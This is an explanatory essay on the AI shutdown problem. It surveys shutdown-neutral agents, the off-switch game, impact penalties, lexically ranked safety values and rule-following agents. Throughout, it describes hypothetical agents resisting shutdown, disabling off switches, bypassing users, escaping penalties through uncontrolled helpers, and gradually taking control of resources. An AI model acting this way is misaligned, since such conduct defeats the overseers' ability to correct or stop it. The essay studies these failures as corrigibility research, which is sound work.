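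The models identified a uniform choice as best but failed to make one. When asked for random numbers, other models favoured 7 and 42, and changing the order of the options in a prompt changed which ones they tended to choose. Using larger models or raising the randomness setting did not solve the problem. The bias was much weaker in two models that had not gone through the later stages of training, which suggests that those stages make it worse.

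This doesn't rule out DReST, which adjusts the model's probabilities directly through reward. Gu and colleagues instead asked models to follow a probability stated in a prompt. The near-maximal neutrality reported in the first version of Cullen and colleagues' paper shows that training with reward can work. When resisting shutdown would set back its goals, a deployed POST agent should allow shutdown every time, so it doesn't need to choose at random with equal odds.

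The result makes the behavioural test harder to interpret. A model might nearly always choose the long task because that option came first in the prompt, not because of a preference for running longer. Another might choose evenly in a simple test because training had adjusted the probability of a single word, but behave differently when shutdown depended on hundreds of small steps. The biases that Gu and colleagues found suggest that tests of neutrality should at least vary the wording and order of the options.

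### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more and then collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a DReST agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same even if the extra time were worth a thousand coins. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because that measure compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this.

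He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you are jailed, you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

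That shows the agent isn't irrational, but its owner still bears the loss. In the work-and-theft example, the owner's expected balance is $100 if the agent works honestly and $3 if it steals. A neutral agent steals, because it gives weight to the extra dollar but none to the lost chance of a further $100. The threat of shutdown might keep an ordinary maximiser honest, but it doesn't deter a neutral agent.

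How much this matters depends on how often an agent's conduct affects when people shut it down. Random choice between lengths occurs mostly in training, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can still invest for the long term. A milk robot would rarely face a choice where the difference mattered. An agent running a business might face one whenever it could cut corners and risk its owner's trust, and its makers would have to give it preferences against each such act. Thorstad argues that whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is, and he thinks the case for expecting such resistance is incomplete.

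### Stopping when asked

Thorstad suspects that a more ordinary kind of preference may be enough. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad tells him to. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that has received no request.

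A request to stop could change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may then prefer to be off. A request also means that resisting would go against people's wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes can be indifferent to interfering with a button in general but averse to doing so after someone has told it to stop. It would then violate the theorem's condition that interference does not matter in itself.

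Thornley doubts that developers can train an aversion to resisting shutdown that is strong enough to hold in every situation. He offers POST as protection in case the agent's other preferences, including its concern for what people want, turn out badly. Thorstad replies that imperfect alignment is far from the indifference to people it would take to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. "My dog does not always do what I want," he writes, "but he will not eat me." He also expects agents to apply what they learn in training about shutdown requests to new situations, much as a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He welcomes proposals to give them more practice.

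Thorstad asks for less than Thornley. He wants an agent to stop when people have asked it to and its acts would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley wants an agent that never resists shutdown, whatever it believes about the reasons for it. Conditional preferences look sufficient if the agent cares about people and believes their warnings. They give much less protection if the agent has decided that the people are mistaken, as an agent with faulty goals might well do.

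Developers can combine these approaches. A preference for obeying a request over defying it can hold between two lives of the same length, so it is compatible with POST. Thornley points out that even a weak and inconsistent aversion to resisting makes resistance less attractive among lives of the same length, so a neutral agent allows shutdown in more situations.

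## Can an agent be built to defer to people, or to avoid gaining power?

A POST agent allows shutdown because it has no preference about how long it runs. An agent might also allow shutdown because it thinks the person at the switch could be right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can behave this way if its goal is to satisfy a person's preferences and it is unsure what they are, because it then treats what people do as evidence about what is good.

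### Why an uncertain robot waits

Suppose the milk robot is about to buy an unfamiliar brand. Let U be what the purchase is worth to its owner, which is negative if she would rather it didn't happen. The robot can buy the milk without giving her a chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

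A rational owner who knows U lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U, so it compares averages:

- acting is worth E[U];
- switching itself off is worth 0;
- waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average therefore can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

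Say U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the owner allows the good purchase and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, which is the expected harm the owner prevents.

The robot will defer only if it believes that her decision depends on U. If it expected her to press the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, so the robot would act without waiting. Thorstad counts this approach as a standard solution to the shutdown problem. One advantage is that the robot needs no separate aversion to tampering with its switch.

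The robot has less reason to wait as it grows more confident. If it is 99% sure that the purchase is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The model attaches no penalty to asking, but if asking lost the owner time worth 0.2, the robot would go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that her decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their instructions, so it has no further reason to obey.

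### When people make mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. People would not want the car to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

The same trade-off appears in the milk example if the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. For a robot that is 99% sure, waiting beats acting only if *e* is below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours the purchase waits only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. The incentive to wait is therefore weakest for capable systems that are confident in their own judgment, which are the systems people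 most need to be able to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the act go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the act gets better. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answers depend closely on what the act is worth. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

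*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot will disable its switch unless it is uncertain about those preferences. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty is inefficient because it asks the person too often. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

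### When the robot is unsure about the wrong thing

An agent can be uncertain about what an action is worth and still fail to consider the correct value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54.

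The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it rates the risky path as better for either value. An instruction to shut down may convince it that θ is 1, which makes it more inclined to continue. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes an expected loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

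Carey then has the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The human can now recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the robot takes the other one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a detour around the place where the button works, it does. Giving the robot a large reward for being off makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A simple form of utility indifference works if the detour leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly from it, such as by reusing parts of the switch.

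An off switch is meant to work after other safeguards have failed. If an agent defers to people because it is uncertain what they value, its deference depends on a correct prior and a correct account of what they might value. One mistake can therefore impair its judgment and also make it unwilling to accept correction. Carey argues for designs that rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module.

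The robot also needs an accurate model of how people's preferences affect their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual models, which treat people as optimal or as making simple random errors, are much simpler than the real relationship. They work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the model leads to faulty conclusions about that person's preferences. A robot makes this kind of mistake if it treats a deliberate shutdown order as accidental.

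### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a rational human and a shared payoff. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

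| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which earns an average of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. That earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, more than any other pair of policies. So the assistant has a reason to bypass the user even though they share exactly the same payoff.

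If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the person could make every decision herself and earn an average of 2. In general, an assistant can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between those extremes, measures that look sensible can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit, and the assistant stopped asking about one of the two kinds of code. They also construct games in which giving the assistant one more message to use changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

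Bypassing the user maximises her payoff here, so it is harmless if the payoff captures everything she cares about, which Garber and colleagues doubt is usually the case. A user who wants to keep control for its own sake, or in case the assistant's figures are wrong, loses something that isn't included in the table. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their examples arise in practice, but an AI system with more sensors and faster computation than its owner would often conclude that it need not ask.

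### Agents that do not value learning

The off-switch result closely resembles a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether AI agents will meet the theorem's conditions. They might not value learning, and even if they do, they might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The first possibility matters for anyone who wants to combine deference with another structural remedy, because the incentive to defer is particular to maximisers, and weakening maximisation can weaken it. With the figures above, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 finds both acceptable, so if it picks between them at random, it acts without asking half the time. A myopic agent has no reason to wait for an answer that will arrive after its episode ends. Some theories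 of rational choice for risk-averse agents also allow them to turn down free information.

### Charging an agent for changes in its power

A deferential agent has to work out when people know better. A designer could instead penalise an agent directly for becoming more powerful. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), compares what an agent could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing. AUP measures these abilities using a set of auxiliary goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve, just as POWER uses randomly drawn goals.

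Let R(*s*, *a*) be the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *a*₀ be doing nothing for one step. For each auxiliary goal *i*, Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under that goal after taking *a*. The AUP reward is

R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/Z) × Σ |Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) − Q_*i*(*s*, *a*₀)|

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. If rewards are positive, a natural choice for the scale Z is the sum of the values Q_*i*(*s*, *a*₀).

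Suppose the milk robot has three auxiliary goals (sweeping floors, stacking boxes and watering plants), and it could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. Fetching milk earns 5 and changes what the robot could earn on the auxiliary goals by a total of 2. Someone has left a dairy unlocked for a moment. Seizing it earns 20 and would raise the auxiliary values to 40, 35 and 30, a total change of 75. With λ = 10, fetching milk scores 5 − 10 × 2/30, or about 4.3, and seizing the dairy scores 20 − 10 × 75/30 = −5, so the robot fetches milk. With λ = 1, the scores are about 4.9 and 17.5, so the robot seizes the dairy.

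The formula counts losses of ability as well as gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps to avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The penalty for disabling the off switch depends on whether the owner is about to use it. If she is reaching for the switch, a robot that does nothing will soon be off and unable to water any plants. Disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, so the penalty is large. If she has no plans to press the switch, disabling it hardly changes what the robot could achieve, so the penalty is small.

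Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, but a correction is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. AUP relies on the idea that keeping many other goals attainable will often keep the right one attainable too, even though nobody has specified it. In Turner's experiments on small gridworlds, randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make agents cautious yet effective, and AUP compared favourably with a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach other states. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a larger set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal avoided many side effects and reduced performance only modestly.

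Turner also proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, converges when it uses the AUP reward. This shows that an agent can learn the penalised objective, but not that an agent pursuing it is safe.

### Ways round the penalty

Because Q_*i* assumes that the agent acts optimally after the present step, it already includes power that the agent could gain later. Suppose the dairy is unlocked every day. A robot that does nothing now can seize it on the next step, so with γ = 0.99 its three baseline figures are about 39.6, 34.7 and 29.7. Seizing the dairy at once changes them by only about 1% in total. With λ = 10, the penalty falls from 25 to about 0.1, and the robot seizes the dairy. The formula therefore discourages an agent from taking a passing opportunity but does little to discourage it from using power that was always within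 reach. A robot that estimated its abilities from experience, and had never tried seizing anything, might still incur the full penalty, but only because it didn't know what it could do.

The robot can also act through another agent. Suppose it builds a helper that will seize the dairy and deliver the milk but will not take orders from anyone, including the robot. The robot's ability to sweep, stack and water barely changes, so the penalty is almost zero. If the helper obeyed the robot, the robot's abilities would rise and the penalty would be large. So the penalty favours helpers that nobody controls over those the robot controls, which is the opposite of what its designers would want.

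Choosing λ is also difficult, because a low value gives little protection and a high one keeps the agent from doing anything substantial. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of decisions. Such a limit is useful for harms that people can observe and repair, but it helps little if the first bad outcome is an irreversible loss of control.

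### Ranking the task last

An AUP agent weighs its penalty against its task, so a valuable enough task can outweigh any fixed penalty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to prevent this by ranking the task last among five utility functions. The agent adds them up with weights far enough apart that no gain in a lower-ranked function can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. The weights below are one set that satisfies the theorem's conditions if the task's value always stays between −10 and 10.

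| What the agent values | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval instead of acting alone or switching itself off | 1 or −1 | 80 |
| Keeping the off switch as likely to work as before | 0 to −1 | 50 |
| Telling the truth | 1 or −1 | 40 |
| Leaving its ability to pursue other goals unchanged, as in AUP | 0 to −1 | 30 |
| Doing the task | 10 to −10 | 1 |

The proof compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of acting alone. If the agent waits but lies, causes the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at the task, its total is 80 − 40 − 30 − 10 = 0. If it acts alone and everything else goes perfectly, its total is −80 + 40 + 10 = −30, so it always waits. When it waits, telling the truth beats lying by at least 30, and having no impact beats having the greatest impact by at least 10. The agent considers its task only when choosing among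 the options that remain.

Nayebi's theorem for a single decision holds regardless of how much each side knows or how irrational the human is. It avoids the problems that Garber and colleagues found because waiting is what the agent values most, not a way to learn something. The proof requires a cap on the task's value, since with these weights a task worth 1,000 would outweigh everything else.

An agent that always asks its overseer for approval can still do harm if the overseer approves a harmful act. Nayebi gives an example in which the act is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything, so the agent does harm while meeting every condition for deference. To prove that the arrangement benefits people on average, he assumes that being off is not harmful in expectation and that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the evidence available to her favours doing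 so. But the agent influences that evidence. When several truthful, low-impact messages are available, it sends the one that most helps its task, given her likely response. That message can leave out something important even though it is true.

### How much error the guarantee allows

In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable impact:

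P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

The three Δs are the safety margins, which are 30, 30 and 10 for the weights in the table. ε_ctrl is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible, and ε_model is the error in its learned total. The margins give a factor of 1/6, so keeping the failure probability below 1% requires a combined error below 0.06. With perfect planning, the learned total would have to be accurate to within 0.015, on a scale of more than 300 points.

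The theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation, although the abstract refers to mean-squared error. Machine-learning systems are usually accurate on average and least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and an agent that maximises a learned score may seek out the situations where the score is wrong. The worst-case requirement makes the remaining problem considerably harder than the ordinary task of gathering data and testing that Nayebi takes it to be.

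The guarantee weakens further over many decisions, because an agent might break a rule now to gain more later. To prevent this, each safety margin must exceed everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist if the discount rate γ is below 1/3 in the most favourable case, and that developers could cap rewards for more patient agents. Without caps, the true limit seems to be lower, because the smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, while the possible later gain is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). This requires γ to be below 1/9, which would make the agent nearly myopic.

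Even at γ = 1/3, the bound for ten rounds includes a factor of about 29,500, so the permitted error is tiny. Nayebi also models the erosion of human oversight with a meter that runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). If the agent commits none of the failures above, the theorem caps the chance that the meter ever passes one half, but over ten rounds the cap is about 99%. The guarantee of net benefit over multiple rounds holds only if the task's expected value never falls below the most that a single step can be worth, which is very demanding.

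Nayebi stipulates that any agent the system creates inherits the same five values. As long as this holds, it closes AUP's loophole for helper agents. If an attacker changes the values, no program can determine for every possible agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

The proposed measures of the five scores in language models include factual accuracy for honesty and the probability the model gives to stopping for deference. Nayebi says the honesty and impact measures work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (units of text), but that agents working for hours would need richer data. The theorems are not accompanied by an experiment on a complete agent of this kind.

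Always waiting for approval also takes a lot of time. The milk robot would have to check with its owner before each act, even when both of them knew what she would say. She could approve whole errands instead, but then she would have to foresee what each errand might involve. An agent running a business might ask for approval thousands of times a day, and an overseer who approves requests without reading them is not as vigilant as Nayebi's proof of net benefit assumes.

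## Can an agent follow rules about acts instead of pursuing outcomes?

Nayebi's agent waits for approval because acting alone always scores worse, but this is true only while the value of its task stays within a fixed range. People often follow rules without making this kind of comparison. Someone who would never read a friend's diary doesn't consider reading it, however interesting it might be. Moral philosophers call a theory deontological if it judges acts by their kind and not only by their results. An agent that decided this way might have less use for power, because no amount of money or influence would make a forbidden act worth choosing.

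### Filters, duties and character

A side constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act whatever the act would achieve. An agent with side constraints chooses in two steps:

1. It removes every option that breaks a rule.
2. It picks the best of the remaining options by its utility function.

Suppose the milk robot can buy milk, which is worth 5, or break into the dairy, which is worth 20. With a penalty of 30 for breaking in, the break-in scores −10 and the robot buys the milk. If a shortage raises the dairy's value to 100, the break-in scores 70 and the robot breaks in. If a filter instead removes the break-in before the robot compares values, the robot buys the milk in both cases, and would do so under any other utility function. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover this procedure, because the robot's choice depends on what the options are as well as on their expected utility.

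Penalties and filters also lead to different choices when breaking a rule once would prevent several other violations. Suppose the robot loses 30 points for each lie, and it will tell five lies tomorrow unless it tells one today. Lying today reduces its total loss from 150 points to 30, so the penalty favors lying. A filter on today's options excludes the lie, whatever happens tomorrow.

A filter protects people only against the acts it forbids. A robot that may not steal or touch its off switch can still hoard money and buy up resources. How much a filter reduces a robot's usefulness depends on how often a forbidden act would have been the best way to do its job. For example, a ban on burglary would hardly ever hinder a robot that fetches milk.

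Duties can replace the goal altogether. The robot's duties might be to bring what is on the list, return the change and answer questions truthfully. Once it has done these, it has nothing left to pursue, so a larger budget would be no use to it. But duties can conflict, for instance when the list costs more than the budget, and then the robot needs a way to rank them.

A designer could also try to give an agent a character trait, such as honesty. An honest agent in this sense doesn't check its sentences against a rule, and it wouldn't look for statements that are true but misleading. A trait might cover situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but it is harder to state and test than a rule. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character, has no widely accepted formulation that makes clear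 predictions about safety.

### Does every agent maximise something?

One objection is that an agent of this kind is still a maximiser, just with an unusual utility function. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently optimised agents will look like expected-utility maximisers, because any agent that didn't would make choices that were bad by its own standards. Richard Ngo discusses one of Yudkowsky's examples in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). An agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started.

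Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 to every other history. The traveller going round in circles therefore maximises a utility function of this kind. So does a creature that only twitches, an example from AI Impacts' response to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

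A robot with side constraints also maximises expected utility if we construct its utility function from its behaviour, but that doesn't make it seek power. Suppose the robot always stops when someone presses its off switch. The constructed function gives 0 to every history in which it fights the switch, so the robot gains no utility from fighting, or from acquiring money or allies. The function also can't help anyone predict what the robot will do, because they would need to know that already to write the function down. Every agent is a "maximiser" in this sense, so the word doesn't distinguish agents that seek power from those that don't.

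By contrast, a robot that *plans* to twitch as often as possible might seek spare parts and a guard, because breaking down would mean fewer twitches. The arguments for expecting power-seeking apply to agents that choose their acts for their later results, and the recipe doesn't turn an agent into such an agent.

Ngo considers saving Yudkowsky's argument by allowing only utility functions that give each momentary state of the world a fixed value, which would make the round trip look like a mistake. But this restriction also excludes sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, because one can't tell from any single moment whether the author has succeeded. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and has new memories, so one has to decide which differences count before calling the trip incoherent.

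Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states and not histories. He thinks deontologists and virtue ethicists are better described as caring about histories, and almost everyone reasons like them some of the time. He later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he had compared, but kept his broad conclusion that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real agents will behave.

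AI Impacts argues that considerations of coherence still push agents towards pursuing goals. Training is one plausible source of this push. If developers grade the robot on whether the milk arrives and how much it cost, they will train it out of going round in circles. They might also train it out of keeping a rule, if breaking the rule gets the milk home more cheaply. But developers could instead give zero to any errand on which the robot broke a rule. Training would then favour breaches that they failed to notice.

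### Preferences about more than the future

In the online discussion *consequentialism and corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states compares plans by what the world will be like after it has carried them out, usually long after. These preferences can concern more than one time, such as both the year 3000 and the year 4000. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent is carrying out the plan.

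Byrnes sketches a paperclip maker that rates each plan on how well it fits two descriptions, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" makes this a preference about more than the future. If the agent only wanted people to be in control at the end, it could take over for a century and then hand control back. The second description counts directly against plans that take control from people, so the agent makes fewer paperclips than it could.

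A critic in the same discussion calls the proposal far too abstract and challenges Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a formula for a toy world. If the concept is inconsistent, the critic expects the goal of making paperclips to determine most of what happens. Another participant points out that earlier papers on the shutdown problem, including the one by Soares and colleagues, already defined utility over sequences of acts and observations. Those papers still didn't solve the problem, so letting utility depend on more than future states is not enough.

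Byrnes replies that people have no trouble using concepts that stretch over time, such as going to a football game, although nobody knows how to formalise them. He meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to present a finished design, and he says he has become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. His limited rebuttal seems right. Decision theory allows an agent to care about who is in control along the way, but the approach then depends entirely on how well the agent has learned what "in control" means.

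### Small risks, small steps and other people's acts

Rules about acts are harder to apply when an agent can't be sure what its acts will do. Almost anything an AI does has some chance of seriously hurting someone. D'Alessandro points out that a rule against any chance of serious harm would therefore leave it unable to act at all. Its makers could instead forbid acts whose risk exceeds some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary and gives the AI no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts. An AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should not treat them as equally forbidden. Its makers could tell it to do the least harm whenever every option breaks a rule, but then it would go back to weighing outcomes in the emergencies where a misjudgment would be worst.

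Thresholds also let small risks build up over many acts, as they do for a quantilizer. Suppose the robot may do anything with less than a 1% chance of injuring someone, and each trip to the shop has a 0.5% chance. The robot can make any number of trips if the limit applies to each one separately, but has to stop after two if the limit covers all the trips together.

The same thing can happen without any risk. If the robot buys 1% of the dairy's shares every day, each purchase is legal and harmless, but after 51 days the robot controls the dairy. A rule that caught this would have to either mention the result (a controlling stake) or apply to whole plans. Filtering plans is a reasonable answer if the agent plans the takeover from the start, but it doesn't help if the agent just buys shares whenever they are cheap.

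An agent can also get others to do what its rules forbid it to do. A robot that must not break into the dairy might hire someone who will, or build a second robot without the rule. Its makers could forbid it to *cause* a break-in, but many innocent acts, such as telling a customer when the dairy closes, make a break-in slightly more likely. So the makers must again decide how much risk to allow, this time from other people's behaviour.

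It also matters whether a rule forbids the agent from committing violations or requires it to prevent them. The table shows what an agent does under three versions of a rule against lying when one lie now would prevent five later ones.

| Version of the rule | If the five lies would be its own | If the five lies would be other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie now | Does not lie | Does not lie |
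| Tell as few lies as possible | Lies | Does not lie |
| Make sure there are as few lies as possible | Lies | Lies |

The last version is a goal about outcomes, and power would help an agent achieve it a great deal. An agent that wanted as little lying in the world as possible could use surveillance, money and control over what people publish. Even the middle version can give an agent a reason to resist its makers. If the robot expects them to retrain it to tell customers white lies, it can tell fewer lies in total by preventing the retraining.

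The rule "Do not lie now" avoids both problems because it gives the agent no outcome to bring about. But it also makes the agent short-sighted in one respect. The robot might take a job today that will require it to lie tomorrow, and then refuse to do the job when the time comes.

### How moral rules could lead to catastrophe

A designer could borrow rules from moral philosophy instead of inventing them. D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI following a standard version of deontology might endanger humanity. He does see why deontology is attractive, since it is popular, formal logics of duty already exist, and many versions put great weight on not harming people.

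Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit, which helps to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save another. But anyone who has a child creates a life with suffering in it as well as pleasure. Suppose a benefit must be ten times as large as a harm to justify causing it, and a life contains 600 units of good and 100 of bad. Having the child is then wrong, because the good is only six times the bad, even though the life is well worth living. If the principle applies to every birth, people ought to let humanity die out.

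The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take similar premises further. Driving to the shop holds up other drivers for a few seconds, which can change when people conceive children and therefore which children exist. The driver has then helped to cause every harm in those children's lives. If she had stayed at home, she would only have allowed whatever harms occurred instead, which is much less serious on many deontological views. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible. They present this conclusion as a difficulty for deontologists, not as a recommendation.

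An AI that accepted such arguments might stop working, which would be inconvenient but safe. D'Alessandro thinks that its owners would probably replace it and that it might foresee this. Suppose it expects people to use it, or a modified version of it, to help settle other galaxies and create 10²³ new beings. If its rule is to minimise its own wrongs over time, it has a clear reason to painlessly disable the 10¹⁰ people alive now. If it may not commit any wrongs along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might only need to convince a small group of leaders.

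He finds similar problems in other theories. Contractualists say that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An AI certain of its own principles might dismiss human objections as unreasonable. Some deontologists deny that more deaths are worse than fewer, and suggest settling such choices by a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. Given a choice between extinction and the loss of half the population, that lottery would have a one-in-three chance of picking extinction.

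Deontologists can block several of these steps. D'Alessandro himself accepts Charlotte Unruh's answer to the driving argument, that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk in advance. Having children also becomes permissible in the example if benefits need only be twice as large as harms. But D'Alessandro worries that the theory looks more like ordinary outcome-ranking as harms and benefits approach equal weight.

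A more basic reply is that D'Alessandro's argument concerns complete moral theories, which are meant to judge nearly everything an AI might do. A milk robot with a ban on burglary and no rule about procreation cannot conclude from its rules that it should cause human extinction, because those rules only remove options. D'Alessandro also considers a related suggestion, that designers add absolute safety rules to a moral theory. He objects that the problem of risk is unsolved, and he doubts that the combination would be coherent if the theory demanded what the safety rules forbade. The problem of risk does affect the milk robot, but the conflict doesn't arise because the robot has no underlying moral theory for its rules to contradict.

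He also observes that people would usually give up their favourite theory if they discovered that it led to extinction, and that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o suggests that language models can show some of this good sense, at least in conversation. But it is hard to guarantee that an AI will interpret a rule sensibly. In a reply to commenters on a draft, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI would be prone to unpredictable rules-lawyering. For instance, a robot that must not break into the dairy might talk the night watchman into opening the door.

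### Answering without acting

A route planner on a phone finds good routes but does nothing to stop its user from closing it. It only provides the route, and someone else does the driving. If very capable AI could work this way, it might be useful without having any goal that power would help it achieve.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the system is asked whether a drug works. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, gives a probability of 0.9, and another, with a weight of 0.3, gives 0.2. The system's answer is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

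Once the data and the initial weights of the theories are fixed, each question has exactly one correct answer of this kind, so an ideal predictor cannot adjust its answers to influence what happens. Proponents hope that more computing power will bring a real system closer to this ideal and so make it safer, whereas more capability can make an agent with a faulty goal more dangerous.

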